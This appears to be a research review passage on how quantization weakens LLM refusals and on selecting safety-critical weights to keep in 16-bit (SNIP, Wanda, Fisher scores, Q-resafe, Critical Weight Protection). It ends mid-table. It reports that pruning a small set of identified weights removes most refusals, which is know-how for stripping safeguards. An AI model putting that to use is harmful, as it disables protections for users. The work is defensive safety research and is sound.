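Neither AWQ nor SpQR was designed to preserve refusal. Lin and colleagues calibrated AWQ on text from the Pile, a large general collection, and Dettmers and colleagues calibrated SpQR on RedPajama, an open reproduction of LLaMA's training data. Both methods judge a weight by its effect on the output of its own layer. A weight that matters mainly for refusing can therefore score low because the calibration text may contain few requests that call for refusal, or because the weight changes its layer's output only slightly even when it matters for refusal.

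One reason AWQ and SpQR may fail to protect a safety-critical weight is that its input may be small on general text. For example, a column's input might be 10 on the one token in a thousand where the text contains a harmful request and 0.1 everywhere else, which averages to 0.11. A column whose input is always 1 would score about nine times higher under AWQ's measure, and squaring the inputs, as SpQR does, gives nearly the same ratio. The gap would be wider if the calibration text contained no harmful requests.

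The other reason is that a small change in a layer's output can have a large effect on the answer. *ScaleBITS* (2026) gives a formula that makes this clear. It estimates how much rounding a weight changes the model's loss (its training error) as a product:

|*g*ᵢ| × |*x*ⱼ| × |Δ*w*ᵢⱼ|

The first factor, *g*ᵢ, is the output gradient, which measures how strongly the loss responds to a change in the output of row *i*. The last two are the input and the rounding error. AWQ ranks columns by the input alone, and SpQR uses the input and the rounding error. Neither uses the gradient, so both treat a row that affects whether the model refuses or complies like any other row. Adding refusals to the calibration text would fix the first problem but not this one.

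Including refusal data in the calibration text might not help AWQ much. Lin and colleagues found that calibrating on text from the wrong domain (medical abstracts instead of company emails, or the reverse) raised AWQ's perplexity by only 0.5 to 0.6, compared with 2.3 to 4.9 for GPTQ. AWQ uses little from the calibration text beyond the average size of each input, which makes it robust but also leaves few ways for refusal data to influence the result.

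Methods that adjust weights to compensate for errors can also change a weight a lot without affecting the layer's output on the calibration text, if the weight's input is small there. The same weight may matter a great deal on other text. *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that matching outputs on calibration data does not control how far the weights drift from their original values, and adds a penalty on that distance. SpQR adjusts its outliers too, so the 16-bit value it stores is often not the original one. A safety-critical weight that qualified as an outlier would therefore escape coarse rounding but might still change.

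However, some refusal weights may rank high because they have large inputs on all text. AWQ and SpQR would then protect them by accident, which could be one reason why AWQ barely affected refusal in some of the models described in the previous section.

The closest thing to a test is *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which changed only the objective of OSTQuant, a method that transforms the weights before rounding to preserve the model's outputs. The new objective moves the quantized model's predictions towards those of the aligned model and away from those of the pretrained model that preceded alignment. It used Wikipedia text and no safety data. With weights and activations both at 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.5% on SafetyBench, the multiple-choice safety test, under the original objective and 60.1% under the new one, compared with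 62.6% for the 16-bit model. The new objective made perplexity slightly worse (8.41 instead of 8.29).

So the objective can affect safety separately from perplexity, at least in that model. However, the gain was only 0.8 points for Llama-2-7B and 0.3 for Qwen2-7B, and SafetyBench does not measure refusal. Wee and colleagues also exempted no weights, so they did not test whether a better ranking would find the right ones to exempt.

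Some evidence suggests that gradients improve the ranking for general tasks. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment on two models trained for coding, with 5% or 10% of the weight groups kept in 16-bit and the rest at 4 bits. Choosing the groups by a gradient-based score gave better coding results on average than choosing them by weight size, at random, or by a layer-output score of the kind SpQR uses. Combining the gradient-based and layer-output scores did slightly better still. Al Hakim and colleagues also use gradients in Critical Weight Protection, but they compute them on harmful requests as well as general text, which addresses both reasons why a refusal weight might rank low.

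## How is a weight's importance for refusal scored?

Researchers estimate each weight's importance for refusal using three scores, SNIP, Wanda and the squared gradient, which need only a little refusal data. Measuring importance directly would take billions of experiments, each altering one weight and rerunning the model. The scores can rank the same weights in quite different orders, partly because SNIP and Wanda estimate the effect of deleting a weight, while the squared gradient measures sensitivity to a small change.

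### Turning refusal into a number

SNIP and the squared gradient both start from the loss on a refusal. If *x* is a harmful request and *y* is a refusal, then

L = −log p(*y* | *x*)

Here p(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model assigns to the refusal *y* given the request *x*. The loss rises as the refusal becomes less likely, from 0.22 at a probability of 0.8 to 0.92 at 0.4.

The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the slope of the loss as that weight changes. If a weight has a gradient of 0.1, raising the weight by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.001. Backpropagation, the procedure developers use to train models, finds the gradients of all the weights in a single backward pass, so scoring takes little compute. Wei and colleagues report that an experiment that scores and prunes the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat typically takes 0.2 GPU hours.

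### SNIP

SNIP comes from a 2019 pruning method whose name is short for single-shot network pruning. It multiplies each weight by its gradient:

I_SNIP(*w*ᵢⱼ) = average over the refusal data of |*w*ᵢⱼ × ∂L/∂*w*ᵢⱼ|

The weight in row *i* and column *j* of a matrix is *w*ᵢⱼ, and ∂L/∂*w*ᵢⱼ is the gradient of the loss L with respect to that weight for one pair of request and refusal. Deleting a weight sets it to zero, a change equal to its full size, so multiplying its size by the gradient estimates how much the loss would change.

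The formula takes the absolute value for each pair before averaging. This matters a lot when the model wrote the refusals itself, as in Wei and colleagues' experiments. A change that makes one of a model's answers more likely must make others less likely, so the positive and negative gradients nearly cancel over many of its own answers, and a signed average would make almost every weight look unimportant.

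SNIP assumes that the slope of the loss stays constant between the weight's current value and zero, which is less plausible for a large weight than for a small one. It also scores each weight separately, although compression changes many at once.

### Wanda

Wanda, the pruning method that Hasan and colleagues used on attention layers, needs no gradients. Its score is

I_Wanda(*w*ᵢⱼ) = |*w*ᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖₂

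Xⱼ lists the values that input *j* takes across the tokens of the scoring text, and ‖Xⱼ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, an input that is 3 on one token and 4 on the only other token has a norm of 5. Wei and colleagues count only the inputs that the layer receives on the tokens of the refusal, not those of the harmful request.

For a single token, Wanda scores a weight by multiplying its size by its input, as in the earlier four-weight example. The score equals the size of the change in the layer's output if that one weight is removed. Like AWQ and SpQR, it doesn't account for how later layers use that change. A high Wanda score on refusal data therefore identifies a weight that strongly affects its layer's output while the model writes a refusal. Many such weights may be used for grammar rather than for refusal specifically.

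### The squared gradient

Critical Weight Protection, the method of Al Hakim and colleagues, ignores the size of the weight and squares the gradient:

I(*θ*) = average over the scoring data of (∂L/∂*θ*)²

Here *θ* is any single weight. This average approximates one entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, a table with a row and a column for every weight. The diagonal entry F for a weight measures how quickly the model's probabilities shift as that weight moves. Changing only that weight by a small amount δ shifts the probabilities by about ½ × F × δ², as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. The score leaves out the off-diagonal entries, which describe how pairs of weights interact.

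It is also an approximation because Al Hakim and colleagues use fixed texts from a dataset, whereas the exact Fisher information averages over answers sampled from the model.

Squaring the gradients before averaging them favours weights that matter a lot for a few requests. Suppose one weight has a gradient of 1 on every request, and another has a gradient of 5 on one request in ten and 0 on the rest. Their average absolute gradients are 1.0 and 0.5, but their average squared gradients are 1.0 and 2.5, so squaring reverses their ranking. This could help to protect a weight that matters only for, say, requests about weapons. In practice the difference may be small. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, report that squaring the gradient rarely mattered in their experiments, although they scored weights for general tasks, not refusal.

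### Deleting a weight is not rounding it

The same slope can estimate the damage from deletion or from rounding. Xiao and colleagues derive both from the approximation that the change in loss is the gradient times the change in the weight. Write *g* for the gradient and Q(*w*) for the rounded weight:

damage from deletion ≈ |*g*| × |*w*|

damage from rounding ≈ |*g*| × |Q(*w*) − *w*|

SNIP uses the formula for deletion. That suits a pruning mask, but it can choose badly when the question is which weights to keep in 16-bit. Take two weights:

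| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Gradient | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Rounding error | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Value × gradient (SNIP) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gradient × rounding error | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Squared gradient | 0.01 | 1.0 |

SNIP ranks A above B, and deleting A does more harm than deleting B. But rounding B does an estimated 50 times as much harm as rounding A, so if only one of them can stay in 16-bit, it should be B.

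The example illustrates a general problem. In integer formats, the rounding error is at most half a step, however large the weight is, so multiplying by the weight's size favours large weights for a reason unrelated to rounding. Scoring by squared gradient avoids this. If every weight had the same rounding error, ranking weights by squared gradient would also rank them by estimated damage.

Rounding errors are not all the same, because each group of weights has its own step. An obvious refinement is to include the error. *Enhancing Ultra-Low-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models Through Saliency-Aware Partial Retraining* (2025) does this in a penalty for retraining quantized models:

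Σ αᵢ × (*w*ᵢ − Q(*w*ᵢ))²

The importance αᵢ is built from squared gradients, computed on 100 samples of general text as in SqueezeLLM, an earlier method. Apart from a factor of ½, each term matches the Fisher estimate above, with the rounding error as δ.

Including the rounding error creates a difficulty of its own, which Xiao and colleagues point out. A weight that happens to lie close to one of the available levels scores almost zero, however large its gradient. That would be correct if the error were known exactly. But the software has to choose the exempt weights before the final quantization, and exempting them slightly changes how the others are rounded. Xiao and colleagues estimate each error from a trial quantization and then multiply by the weight's size as well, to make the score more stable:

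|*w*| × |*g*| × |Q(*w*) − *w*|

This gives 0.002 for A and 0.005 for B, so B still ranks first, but by much less.

On general tasks, this score worked well at extreme compression. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compressed with it to an average of 2.10 bits per weight, reached 49.2% accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 66.5% for the 16-bit model. With SpQR, which used the same task data, accuracy was 25.9% at 2.14 bits, about what guessing among four options would give.

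Xiao and colleagues did not test refusal, but replacing their task data with refusal data would give a refusal score that accounts for rounding. The two studies that kept safety-critical weights in 16-bit used scores that did not account for rounding. Chen and colleagues used SNIP, and Al Hakim and colleagues used squared gradients without the error term. The case against SNIP is so far stronger in theory than in practice, since each score beat the other on one of the two refusal benchmarks in Al Hakim and colleagues' comparison.

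### Refusal weights are often general weights

A weight can score high on refusal data because the model needs it for tasks in general, so a high score alone does not show that the weight is specific to refusal. When Wei and colleagues deleted the top-scoring weights from Llama-2-7B-chat, using either SNIP or Wanda scores, the model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six ordinary tasks also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.375, since three of the tasks offer two options and three usually offer four. The model therefore needs these weights for ordinary tasks, whatever their role in refusal.

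Finding where a model recognizes harm is a poor way to identify the weights that matter for refusal. Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of each of the model's 1,024 attention heads (parallel units within the attention layers) to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. About half the classifiers were more than 95% accurate, and the least accurate reached 78%. Since almost every head carries information about harm, finding it in a particular head is weak evidence that refusal depends on that head. Deleting the heads with the most accurate classifiers raised the attack success rate less, for the same loss of model accuracy, than deleting weights chosen by a score that separates safety from utility.

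The case for separating weights that matter for refusal from those that matter for general ability is strongest when the aim is to explain refusal by deleting weights. It is weaker when the aim is to protect refusal. Keeping a weight in 16-bit does no harm if the weight also serves general ability, and it may well help, because refusal depends on general ability. The reason to separate the two anyway is that memory is limited. AWQ already reduces the error on the columns that matter most on general text, so 16-bit storage may do more good on weights outside those columns. However, a weight vital to both refusal and general ability can then lose its exemption. Chen and colleagues' formula has no utility term, so it keeps such weights.

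### Set difference

Wei and colleagues score every weight twice, once on refusal data and once on utility data, which consists of ordinary requests with helpful answers. They then define two sets:

Sˢ(*q*) = the weights in the top *q*% of their row on refusal data

Sᵘ(*p*) = the weights in the top *p*% of their row on utility data

The safety-critical weights are those in the refusal set but not in the utility set:

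S(*p*, *q*) = Sˢ(*q*) − Sᵘ(*p*)

The superscripts stand for safety and utility. Because weights are ranked within each row, every row contributes equally to Sˢ(*q*), though not necessarily to the final set. Wei and colleagues used SNIP for both scores because it worked slightly better than Wanda in early tests, and they searched for good values of *p* and *q* between 0.1 and 90.

The results for Llama-2-7B-chat also show how much the two sets overlap. The last column of the table is calculated from the others. For example, when *p* and *q* are both 5, the subtraction reduces the refusal set from 5% of all weights to 2.41%, removing 52% of the set.

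| Top *q*% for refusal | Top *p*% for utility | Share of all weights left | Share of the refusal set removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.63% | 37% |
| 3 | 7 | 0.86% | 71% |
| 5 | 5 | 2.41% | 52% |
| 8 | 9 | 2.99% | 63% |

If the two rankings were unrelated, *p* = 5 would remove 5% of the refusal set. The actual overlap is about ten times that, and is larger in the attention matrices than in the rest of each block. The remaining weights still matter for refusal, since deleting about 3% of the model's weights, chosen this way, removes most refusals while accuracy stays above 0.5.

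Set difference removes a weight from the safety-critical set if it falls just inside the top *p*% for utility, even if it has the highest refusal score in its row. A weight just outside that cutoff stays in the set.

### Subtracting one score from the other

Critical Weight Protection instead subtracts the scores themselves:

SAFESCORE(*θ*) = I_safe(*θ*) − β × I_gen(*θ*)

I_safe is the average squared gradient on harmful requests from AdvBench, and I_gen is the same quantity on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions with answers. The constant β sets how heavily general importance counts against a weight, and Al Hakim and colleagues use β = 1 in their main experiments. They adapted the idea from a method that rounds the weights in a medical image classifier linked to the demographic groups it already serves well. For the language model, they replaced the well-served groups with general ability.

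Subtraction has an odd consequence for weights that do very little. Consider four invented weights, with β = 1:

| Weight | I_safe | I_gen | SAFESCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matters mainly for refusal | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Inert | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Vital to both | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| Matters mainly for general ability | 2 | 8 | −6 |

If two of the four weights in the table stay in 16-bit, the inert weight is one of them, although rounding it would change almost nothing. The weight vital to both refusal and utility is rounded, even though it matters more for refusal than any of the others. Set difference would also drop this shared weight, but it would not select the inert one, because removing the top weight for utility from the top two for refusal leaves only the weight that matters mainly for refusal.

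This matters when the protected fraction is large. Al Hakim and colleagues keep 60% of the weights in 16-bit in their main experiments. If fewer than 60% of all weights score above zero, the protected set must include some that are inert or more important for general ability than for refusal, and the inert ones are chosen first. Either way, the rounded weights include those with the most negative scores, which matter most for general ability. AWQ's rescaling may limit the damage, and the protected models did no worse than the 16-bit originals on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. Also requiring a minimum I_safe would keep inert weights out of the protected set.

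The subtraction also requires the two scores to be on the same scale. If gradients on the harmful requests are ten times as large as on ordinary ones, the squared gradients are a hundred times as large, and subtracting I_gen barely affects the ranking. Al Hakim and colleagues found that changing β from 0.5 to 1.5 moved the ASR on Do-Not-Answer by at most one point for Llama-3.1-8B. They take this to mean that β needs little tuning. But the ASR would also barely change if one term were much larger than the other, and a threefold range of β is too narrow to distinguish the two explanations.

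Al Hakim and colleagues also score each weight's importance for fairness. They compute this FAIRSCORE with the same kind of subtraction, using pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences for fairness and Wikipedia text for general importance. They then rank the weights by FAIRSCORE + SAFESCORE, so a weight can stay in 16-bit because it matters for fairness, even if it doesn't matter for refusal.

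They tested whether the direction of the subtraction matters by swapping the two terms of FAIRSCORE, so that it favoured weights important for general ability. Fairness was then worse than with ordinary AWQ. This is decent evidence that the ranking carries information about fairness, but they report no such test for SAFESCORE.

### Which answers to score

To build their refusal data, Wei and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-chat the 420 AdvBench requests they had not reserved for testing and collected 7,220 pairs of a request and the model's refusal. Each score uses a random sample of 128 of these pairs and another 128 from Alpaca-Cleaned, a filtered set of ordinary instructions.

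They also shortened the refusals to the part where the model declines, such as an opening apology, which cut the average length from about 176 tokens to 49. Set difference worked about equally well with the full or shortened refusals, which suggests that the opening of a refusal contains most of the useful information.

Al Hakim and colleagues also use 128 AdvBench samples, but do not say which answers they compute the loss on. AdvBench pairs each request with the start of a compliant answer, typically beginning "Sure, here is". If they used these answers unchanged, their scores would measure each weight's effect on compliance rather than refusal.

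Whether the score uses refusal text or compliant text might matter less than it seems. Suppose a model chooses between two openings, a refusal with probability 0.99 and a compliant one with probability 0.01. Any change that makes one more likely makes the other less likely, so for that request both texts rank the weights in the same order. But the log-probability of the compliant opening changes 99 times as much, so its squared gradient is about 9,800 times as large. Using compliant text could therefore make I_safe so much larger than I_gen that the subtraction would do almost nothing. The requests that the model refuses most firmly would also dominate the average. The text after the opening would score weights for writing a compliant answer, which is not obviously the same as refusing.

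Chen and colleagues' data are unclear for a different reason. They average SNIP scores over a calibration dataset and, according to an appendix, used Alpaca-cleaned to identify and isolate safety-critical weights. Wei and colleagues used a filtered version of the same dataset to measure utility. If Chen and colleagues' scores came mainly from ordinary requests, those scores would largely measure general importance, and the benefit of keeping the selected weights in 16-bit would be weak evidence about refusal weights in particular.

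### How far the data decide the selection

Even when the data is clearly described, scoring with a different sample of harmful requests can select different weights. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, scored the weights of several models on ten safety datasets of 128 examples each. One dataset followed Wei and colleagues' recipe, and the other nine were samples from a public collection of harmful questions and answers. To measure overlap, they divided the number of weights selected with all ten datasets by the number selected with at least one. A value of 1 would mean ten identical selections.

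| Llama-2-7B-chat | Overlap of the ten selections | After removing utility weights |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.29–0.42 | 0.17–0.24 |
| Wanda | 0.57–0.72 | 0.27–0.35 |

The ranges cover different cut-offs for a top weight. Results were similar for a larger Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Scoring whole rows or columns instead of single weights did not help much either. One such method had an overlap of 0.62 on Llama-2-7B-chat, which fell to 0.16 after the utility weights were removed.

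Wanda's higher overlap is not evidence that it identifies refusal weights better, because one of the two factors in its score is the weight's size, which is the same whatever the data. A score that used size alone would have an overlap of 1 and contain no information about refusal. The sharp drop in overlap after removing utility weights fits this explanation, since many of the weights Wanda selects consistently are also important on ordinary text.

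Li and colleagues conclude that current methods fail to find a stable, dataset-independent set of safety weights. That is right if the set has to be exact, but their measure is strict, because a weight selected by nine of the ten datasets counts as a disagreement. An overlap of 0.29 means that at least 29% of each selection is common to all ten, whereas ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have essentially nothing in common. Two selections could also differ in many weights and still preserve refusal equally well, which overlap cannot measure.

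The overlap of 0.29 was for SNIP with the top 1% of weights. At that overlap, the ten datasets together select at most about 3.5% of all weights. Someone unsure which harmful requests to score could therefore protect all of these weights, using no more than three and a half times the storage needed for one dataset's selection.

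## Do models refuse more reliably when the selected weights stay in 16-bit?

In the two studies that have tested this, models mostly refused more harmful requests when selected weights stayed in 16-bit than when AWQ rounded every weight. But neither study shows that the choice of weights made the difference. One kept 60% of all weights in 16-bit, and the other probably did too. Neither tested keeping the same number of randomly chosen weights in 16-bit instead.

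Le (2026), in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, proposes a third test that would keep neurons tied to refusal at higher precision, but leaves it for a later stage of the work and reports no results.

### SNIP-selected weights in Llama-2 and Gemma

The main method of Chen and colleagues, Q-resafe, leaves every weight quantized. It trains a quantized model with direct preference optimization, using the 16-bit model's answers as preferred and the quantized model's own answers as rejected. The training changes only the weights with the highest SNIP scores, and the changes end up in the same low-bit format as the rest of the model. Most of the paper's results come from this trained version, and they are weak evidence about exemption because the training can restore refusal whichever weights it changes. For a QLoRA model, ordinary preference optimization without the selection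 step reached the same attack success rate (ASR) as Q-resafe, 2.4%.

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues left out the training. They computed SNIP scores on the full-precision model, kept the highest-scoring weights in 16-bit, rounded the others to 4 bits, and measured the ASR under six sampling settings. In the tables below, "protected" means this training-free variant, and the last row gives the average change from the 16-bit model in percentage points.

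| Llama-2-7B-chat | 16-bit | AWQ, 4-bit | Protected, 4-bit | AWQ, 8-bit | Protected, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8% | 37.1% | 30.6% | 35.5% | 26.8% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 25.8% | 30.3% | 25.7% | 29.2% | 21.4% |
| Top-k 500 | 26.1% | 38.2% | 26.4% | 35.9% | 23.5% |
| Top-k 200 | 18.2% | 35.0% | 18.4% | 34.1% | 17.1% |
| Top-p 0.95 | 22.5% | 35.5% | 23.8% | 33.7% | 22.1% |
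| Top-p 0.7 | 25.1% | 42.4% | 25.0% | 39.1% | 23.9% |
| Average change | | +11.8 | +0.4 | +10.0 | −2.1 |

| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 16-bit | AWQ, 4-bit | Protected, 4-bit | AWQ, 8-bit | Protected, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 9.4% | 15.2% | 9.8% | 15.1% | 9.7% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 9.3% | 15.0% | 9.6% | 14.9% | 9.3% |
| Top-k 500 | 9.6% | 15.5% | 10.3% | 15.5% | 9.8% |
| Top-k 200 | 9.6% | 15.4% | 10.3% | 15.2% | 9.8% |
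| Top-p 0.95 | 10.1% | 16.6% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 10.4% |
| Top-p 0.7 | 10.4% | 17.9% | 11.1% | 17.7% | 10.5% |
| Average change | | +6.2 | +0.6 | +6.0 | +0.2 |

At 4 bits, protection removed about 97% of the increase in ASR that AWQ caused in Llama-2 and 90% of the increase in Gemma. Chen and colleagues understate AWQ's effect in their summary, where they report increases of up to 7.3 points for Llama-2 and 5.8 for Gemma. Those figures are for a temperature of 0.95. The largest increases in their table are 17.3 and 7.5 points.

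Chen and colleagues call the protected model "4-bit" but do not state what share of its weights stayed in 16-bit. Their project page gives no figure either, but their default elsewhere in the paper is 60%. At that share, the model would average more than 11 bits per weight, so it would be closer in size to the original than to the AWQ model it outperformed.

### A puzzle in the 8-bit results

Rounding error was already a poor explanation for why AWQ harmed Llama-2's refusals almost as much at 8 bits as at 4, and the protected models make it even less likely. At 4 bits, the protected Llama-2 had large errors in all its unselected weights but still matched the original to within half a point on average. For rounding to explain both results, refusal would have to be extremely sensitive to tiny errors in the selected weights and barely affected by much larger errors in the rest.

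A simpler explanation is that Chen and colleagues did not run all the models the same way. Regardless of the number of bits, the two AWQ models resemble each other, and the two protected models resemble the 16-bit original. Comparing the two top-k settings shows the same grouping. Lowering the limit from 500 tokens to 200 should have little effect, because the model rarely gives much probability to tokens ranked 201 to 500, and it had little effect in Gemma. In Llama-2, however, it lowered the ASR by 7.9 points for the 16-bit model and by 8.0 and 6.4 points for the protected models, but by only 3.2 and 1.8 points for the AWQ models.

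Different software, chat formatting or sampling code for the AWQ models could produce this grouping, in which case some of the apparent benefit of protection would come from the change of set-up. The paper does not describe the runs in enough detail to tell. Chen and colleagues could check by running the protected model's code with no weights exempted. If rounding caused the AWQ model's loss of refusals, this run should reproduce it.

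The paper also contains some errors. Chen and colleagues say Llama-2's ASR rises from 29.8% to 42.4% at a temperature of 0.95, but the 42.4% figure is for the top-p 0.7 setting. The AlpacaEval scores of the 4-bit and 8-bit AWQ versions of Llama-2 are also swapped between two tables.

That swap slightly affects the utility comparison. The 4-bit protected Llama-2 scored 69.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 71.4% for the 16-bit model and either 69.4% or 68.4% for AWQ. Gemma scored 66.4% with protection, 66.5% at 16 bits and 65.4% with AWQ. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the differences could easily be chance. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored from 1 to 10, all the models were within 0.14 points of their originals. Evidently, neither protection nor AWQ seriously damaged utility.

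### What the mixed-precision appendix compares

Chen and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for a comparison with mixed-precision methods, which store different weights at different precisions. A comparison of that kind could have shown whether SNIP picks better weights than some other rule. The appendix instead gives the ASR of three quantization methods before and after the Q-resafe patch:

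| | LLM.int8() | NF4 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 19.2% | 23.9% | 35.2% |
| After the patch | 5.2% | 5.5% | 6.0% |

LLM.int8() uses some mixed precision, because it handles a few columns with very large inputs in 16-bit. NF4 and FP4 are 4-bit formats with unevenly spaced levels. Each comparison is between a model and its own patched version, so SNIP is not tested against any other way of selecting weights. Chen and colleagues also do not say whether the patch included training here. If it did, as in most of their experiments, the training could account for the whole improvement.

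### Critical Weight Protection in English

Al Hakim and colleagues do state their protected fraction, 60%, and they applied AWQ to the remaining weights.

The English evaluation used three tests of refusal and a fourth test, SafetyBench, that does not measure refusal. Do-Not-Answer has 939 requests, and its results are averages over three random seeds. MultiJail has 315 requests per language and was also run with three seeds. For HEx-PHI, the model answered each of 300 requests under 49 sampling settings. A scoring model then picked the answer to each request that looked most harmful, and a classifier decided whether that answer was harmful.

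In this table, the HEx-PHI percentages are converted to numbers of requests:

| Model | Version | Do-Not-Answer: ASR | HEx-PHI: harmful answers out of 300 | MultiJail (English): safe answers | SafetyBench: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 16-bit | 5.4% | 28 | 92.9% | 66.6% |
| | AWQ | 8.0% | 26 | 93.7% | 66.7% |
| | Protected | 6.6% | 28 | 92.5% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16-bit | 6.1% | 29 | 83.3% | 76.5% |
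| | AWQ | 6.0% | 27 | 80.6% | 75.9% |
| | Protected | 4.3% | 22 | 90.3% | 75.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16-bit | 3.2% | 38 | 87.1% | 80.4% |
| | AWQ | 3.6% | 42 | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| | Protected | 3.3% | 30 | 88.6% | 81.3% |

The protected model was safer than the AWQ model in seven of the nine comparisons on refusal, and both exceptions were with Gemma. But many of the differences are small. On HEx-PHI, the protected Llama had an ASR of 7.3%, compared with 9.7% for the 16-bit model, a difference of seven requests. The difference between the protected model and the AWQ model was only five requests.

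Al Hakim and colleagues report only the totals, not how many answers changed in each direction, and the odds that the seven-request difference is due to chance depend on those counts. If seven answers changed from harmful to safe and none changed the other way, chance would produce a difference at least that large one time in 64. If 17 became safe and 10 became harmful, it would do so about one time in four.

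Al Hakim and colleagues report how much the ASR on Do-Not-Answer varied between seeds, but not for the protected models. If the protected models varied as much as the AWQ models, Llama's improvement over AWQ was about four times its standard error, while Gemma's and Qwen's were less than twice theirs. The same calculation for MultiJail puts Llama's 9.6-point improvement at about four standard errors too. Three seeds give only a rough idea of the variation, and they do not show how much the results depend on the choice of requests. Still, Llama probably refused more often with protection, whatever the cause. Its gains were far larger in Korean and Arabic.

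A more basic problem is that AWQ did little damage for protection to repair. On Do-Not-Answer and HEx-PHI, it raised the ASR in only three of the six combinations of model and test. The clearest case is Gemma on Do-Not-Answer, where AWQ raised the ASR by 2.6 points and protection removed slightly more than half of that. For Llama, AWQ left both rates slightly below those of the 16-bit model.

AWQ's small effect on HEx-PHI also makes the disagreement between the two studies harder to explain. Picking the worst of 49 answers closely resembles Chen and colleagues' decoding attack. Yet AWQ made Gemma-7B slightly safer on HEx-PHI, while Chen and colleagues found an average increase of 6.2 points for the same model. The number of answers per request therefore explains less of the gap than the Do-Not-Answer results alone suggest.

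### Utility, and a trial with GPTQ

Al Hakim and colleagues measured utility with AlpacaEval. A Gemini model compared each answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the score is the share of comparisons that the tested model won.

| Model | 16-bit | AWQ | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 60.2% | 59.1% | 61.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% | 72.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 70.7% | 76.5% | 75.0% |

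The protected models lost no measurable utility. Unexpectedly, ordinary AWQ raised the scores of Llama and Qwen by more than five points, over twice the standard error in each case. There is no obvious reason rounding would make a model that much more helpful. The AWQ models may have run with different settings, or they may have written longer answers, which model judges tend to prefer. Either would make comparisons with the 16-bit models less reliable. Comparing the protected models with the AWQ models is safer, and those differences in utility are small enough to be chance.

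Al Hakim and colleagues also tested their protection with GPTQ instead of AWQ, on Qwen-2.5-7B only. GPTQ had lowered the model's SafetyBench accuracy from 80.4% to 78.1%, and protection raised it to 80.7%. This gain is about 300 of SafetyBench's 11,434 questions, which is too large to be chance and is good evidence that protection can recover accuracy on questions about safety. On HEx-PHI, harmful answers fell from 45 to 41, compared with 38 for the 16-bit model, but a difference of four answers is very little evidence about refusal.

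Llama-3.1-8B would have been a more informative choice for testing whether protection can undo damage from quantization. GPTQ had more than halved the model's SafetyBench accuracy and made its English answers less safe.

### Why would a protected model be safer than the original?

Some protected models refused more harmful requests than the 16-bit models they came from. The 8-bit protected Llama-2 had a lower ASR than the original under all six of Chen and colleagues' settings. In Al Hakim and colleagues' English tests, the protected Llama was safer than the original on all three refusal benchmarks, and the protected Qwen was safer on two. Keeping a weight in 16-bit can at best preserve what it did before, so any improvement on the original must come from the rounded weights, chance or a difference in set-up.

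Rounding by itself can raise or lower safety scores, so a compressed model can outscore its original without any protected weights. In *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compressed Llama-2-13B-chat with AWQ and GPTQ and tested its moral judgement on 2,109 short examples, adding prompts designed to mislead it. At 3 and 4 bits, the AWQ models did better than the original because evasive wording misled them less often. The GPTQ models did much worse and often gave an invalid answer or none. Lu and colleagues also found that 3-bit GPTQ lost accuracy on unusual inputs, mainly because the model declined to answer more often. They counted replies such as "I don't know" as refusals, which is different from refusing a harmful request.

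The selection rule in Critical Weight Protection could also make models refuse more. The weights it leaves to be rounded include those that matter most for general ability. Suppose a model refuses when its tendency to refuse is stronger than its tendency to answer. Rounding that weakened only the tendency to answer would produce more refusals without making the model better at recognizing harm. The AlpacaEval results show no sign that the protected models were less willing to answer ordinary requests, but such a shift would appear first on borderline ones.

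A difference in set-up is the easiest explanation to test. If the researchers ran the protected model's code with every weight in 16-bit, the ASR should match the original model's, apart from sampling noise. If it was already lower, the extra refusals would not come from quantization.

### Would other weights have worked as well?

Keeping 60% of the weights in 16-bit should help somewhat even if the weights are chosen at random. Suppose the rounding errors are independent and contribute equally to the error in a layer's output. The variance of the output error is then the sum of the contributions from the individual weights. Exempting a random 60% leaves 40% of the variance, so the typical output error falls to

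√0.4 ≈ 0.63

or 63% of its former size. How much refusal this would restore depends on how refusal responds to error. If the increase in ASR were proportional to the variance, random exemption would remove 60% of it. Chen and colleagues' selection removed 97% for Llama-2 and 90% for Gemma, so on that assumption SNIP did better than chance. But if refusal weakens only once the error passes some threshold, a random selection might restore it completely. Only an experiment with random weights can distinguish these cases, and neither study includes one. The random weights should also match the selected ones in size, so that their neighbours benefit equally.

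One of Al Hakim and colleagues' experiments suggests that the exact ranking may not matter much at this fraction. They also selected 60% of Llama-3.1-8B's weights by SNIP score, following Chen and colleagues' formula:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Do-Not-Answer: ASR | HEx-PHI: harmful answers out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
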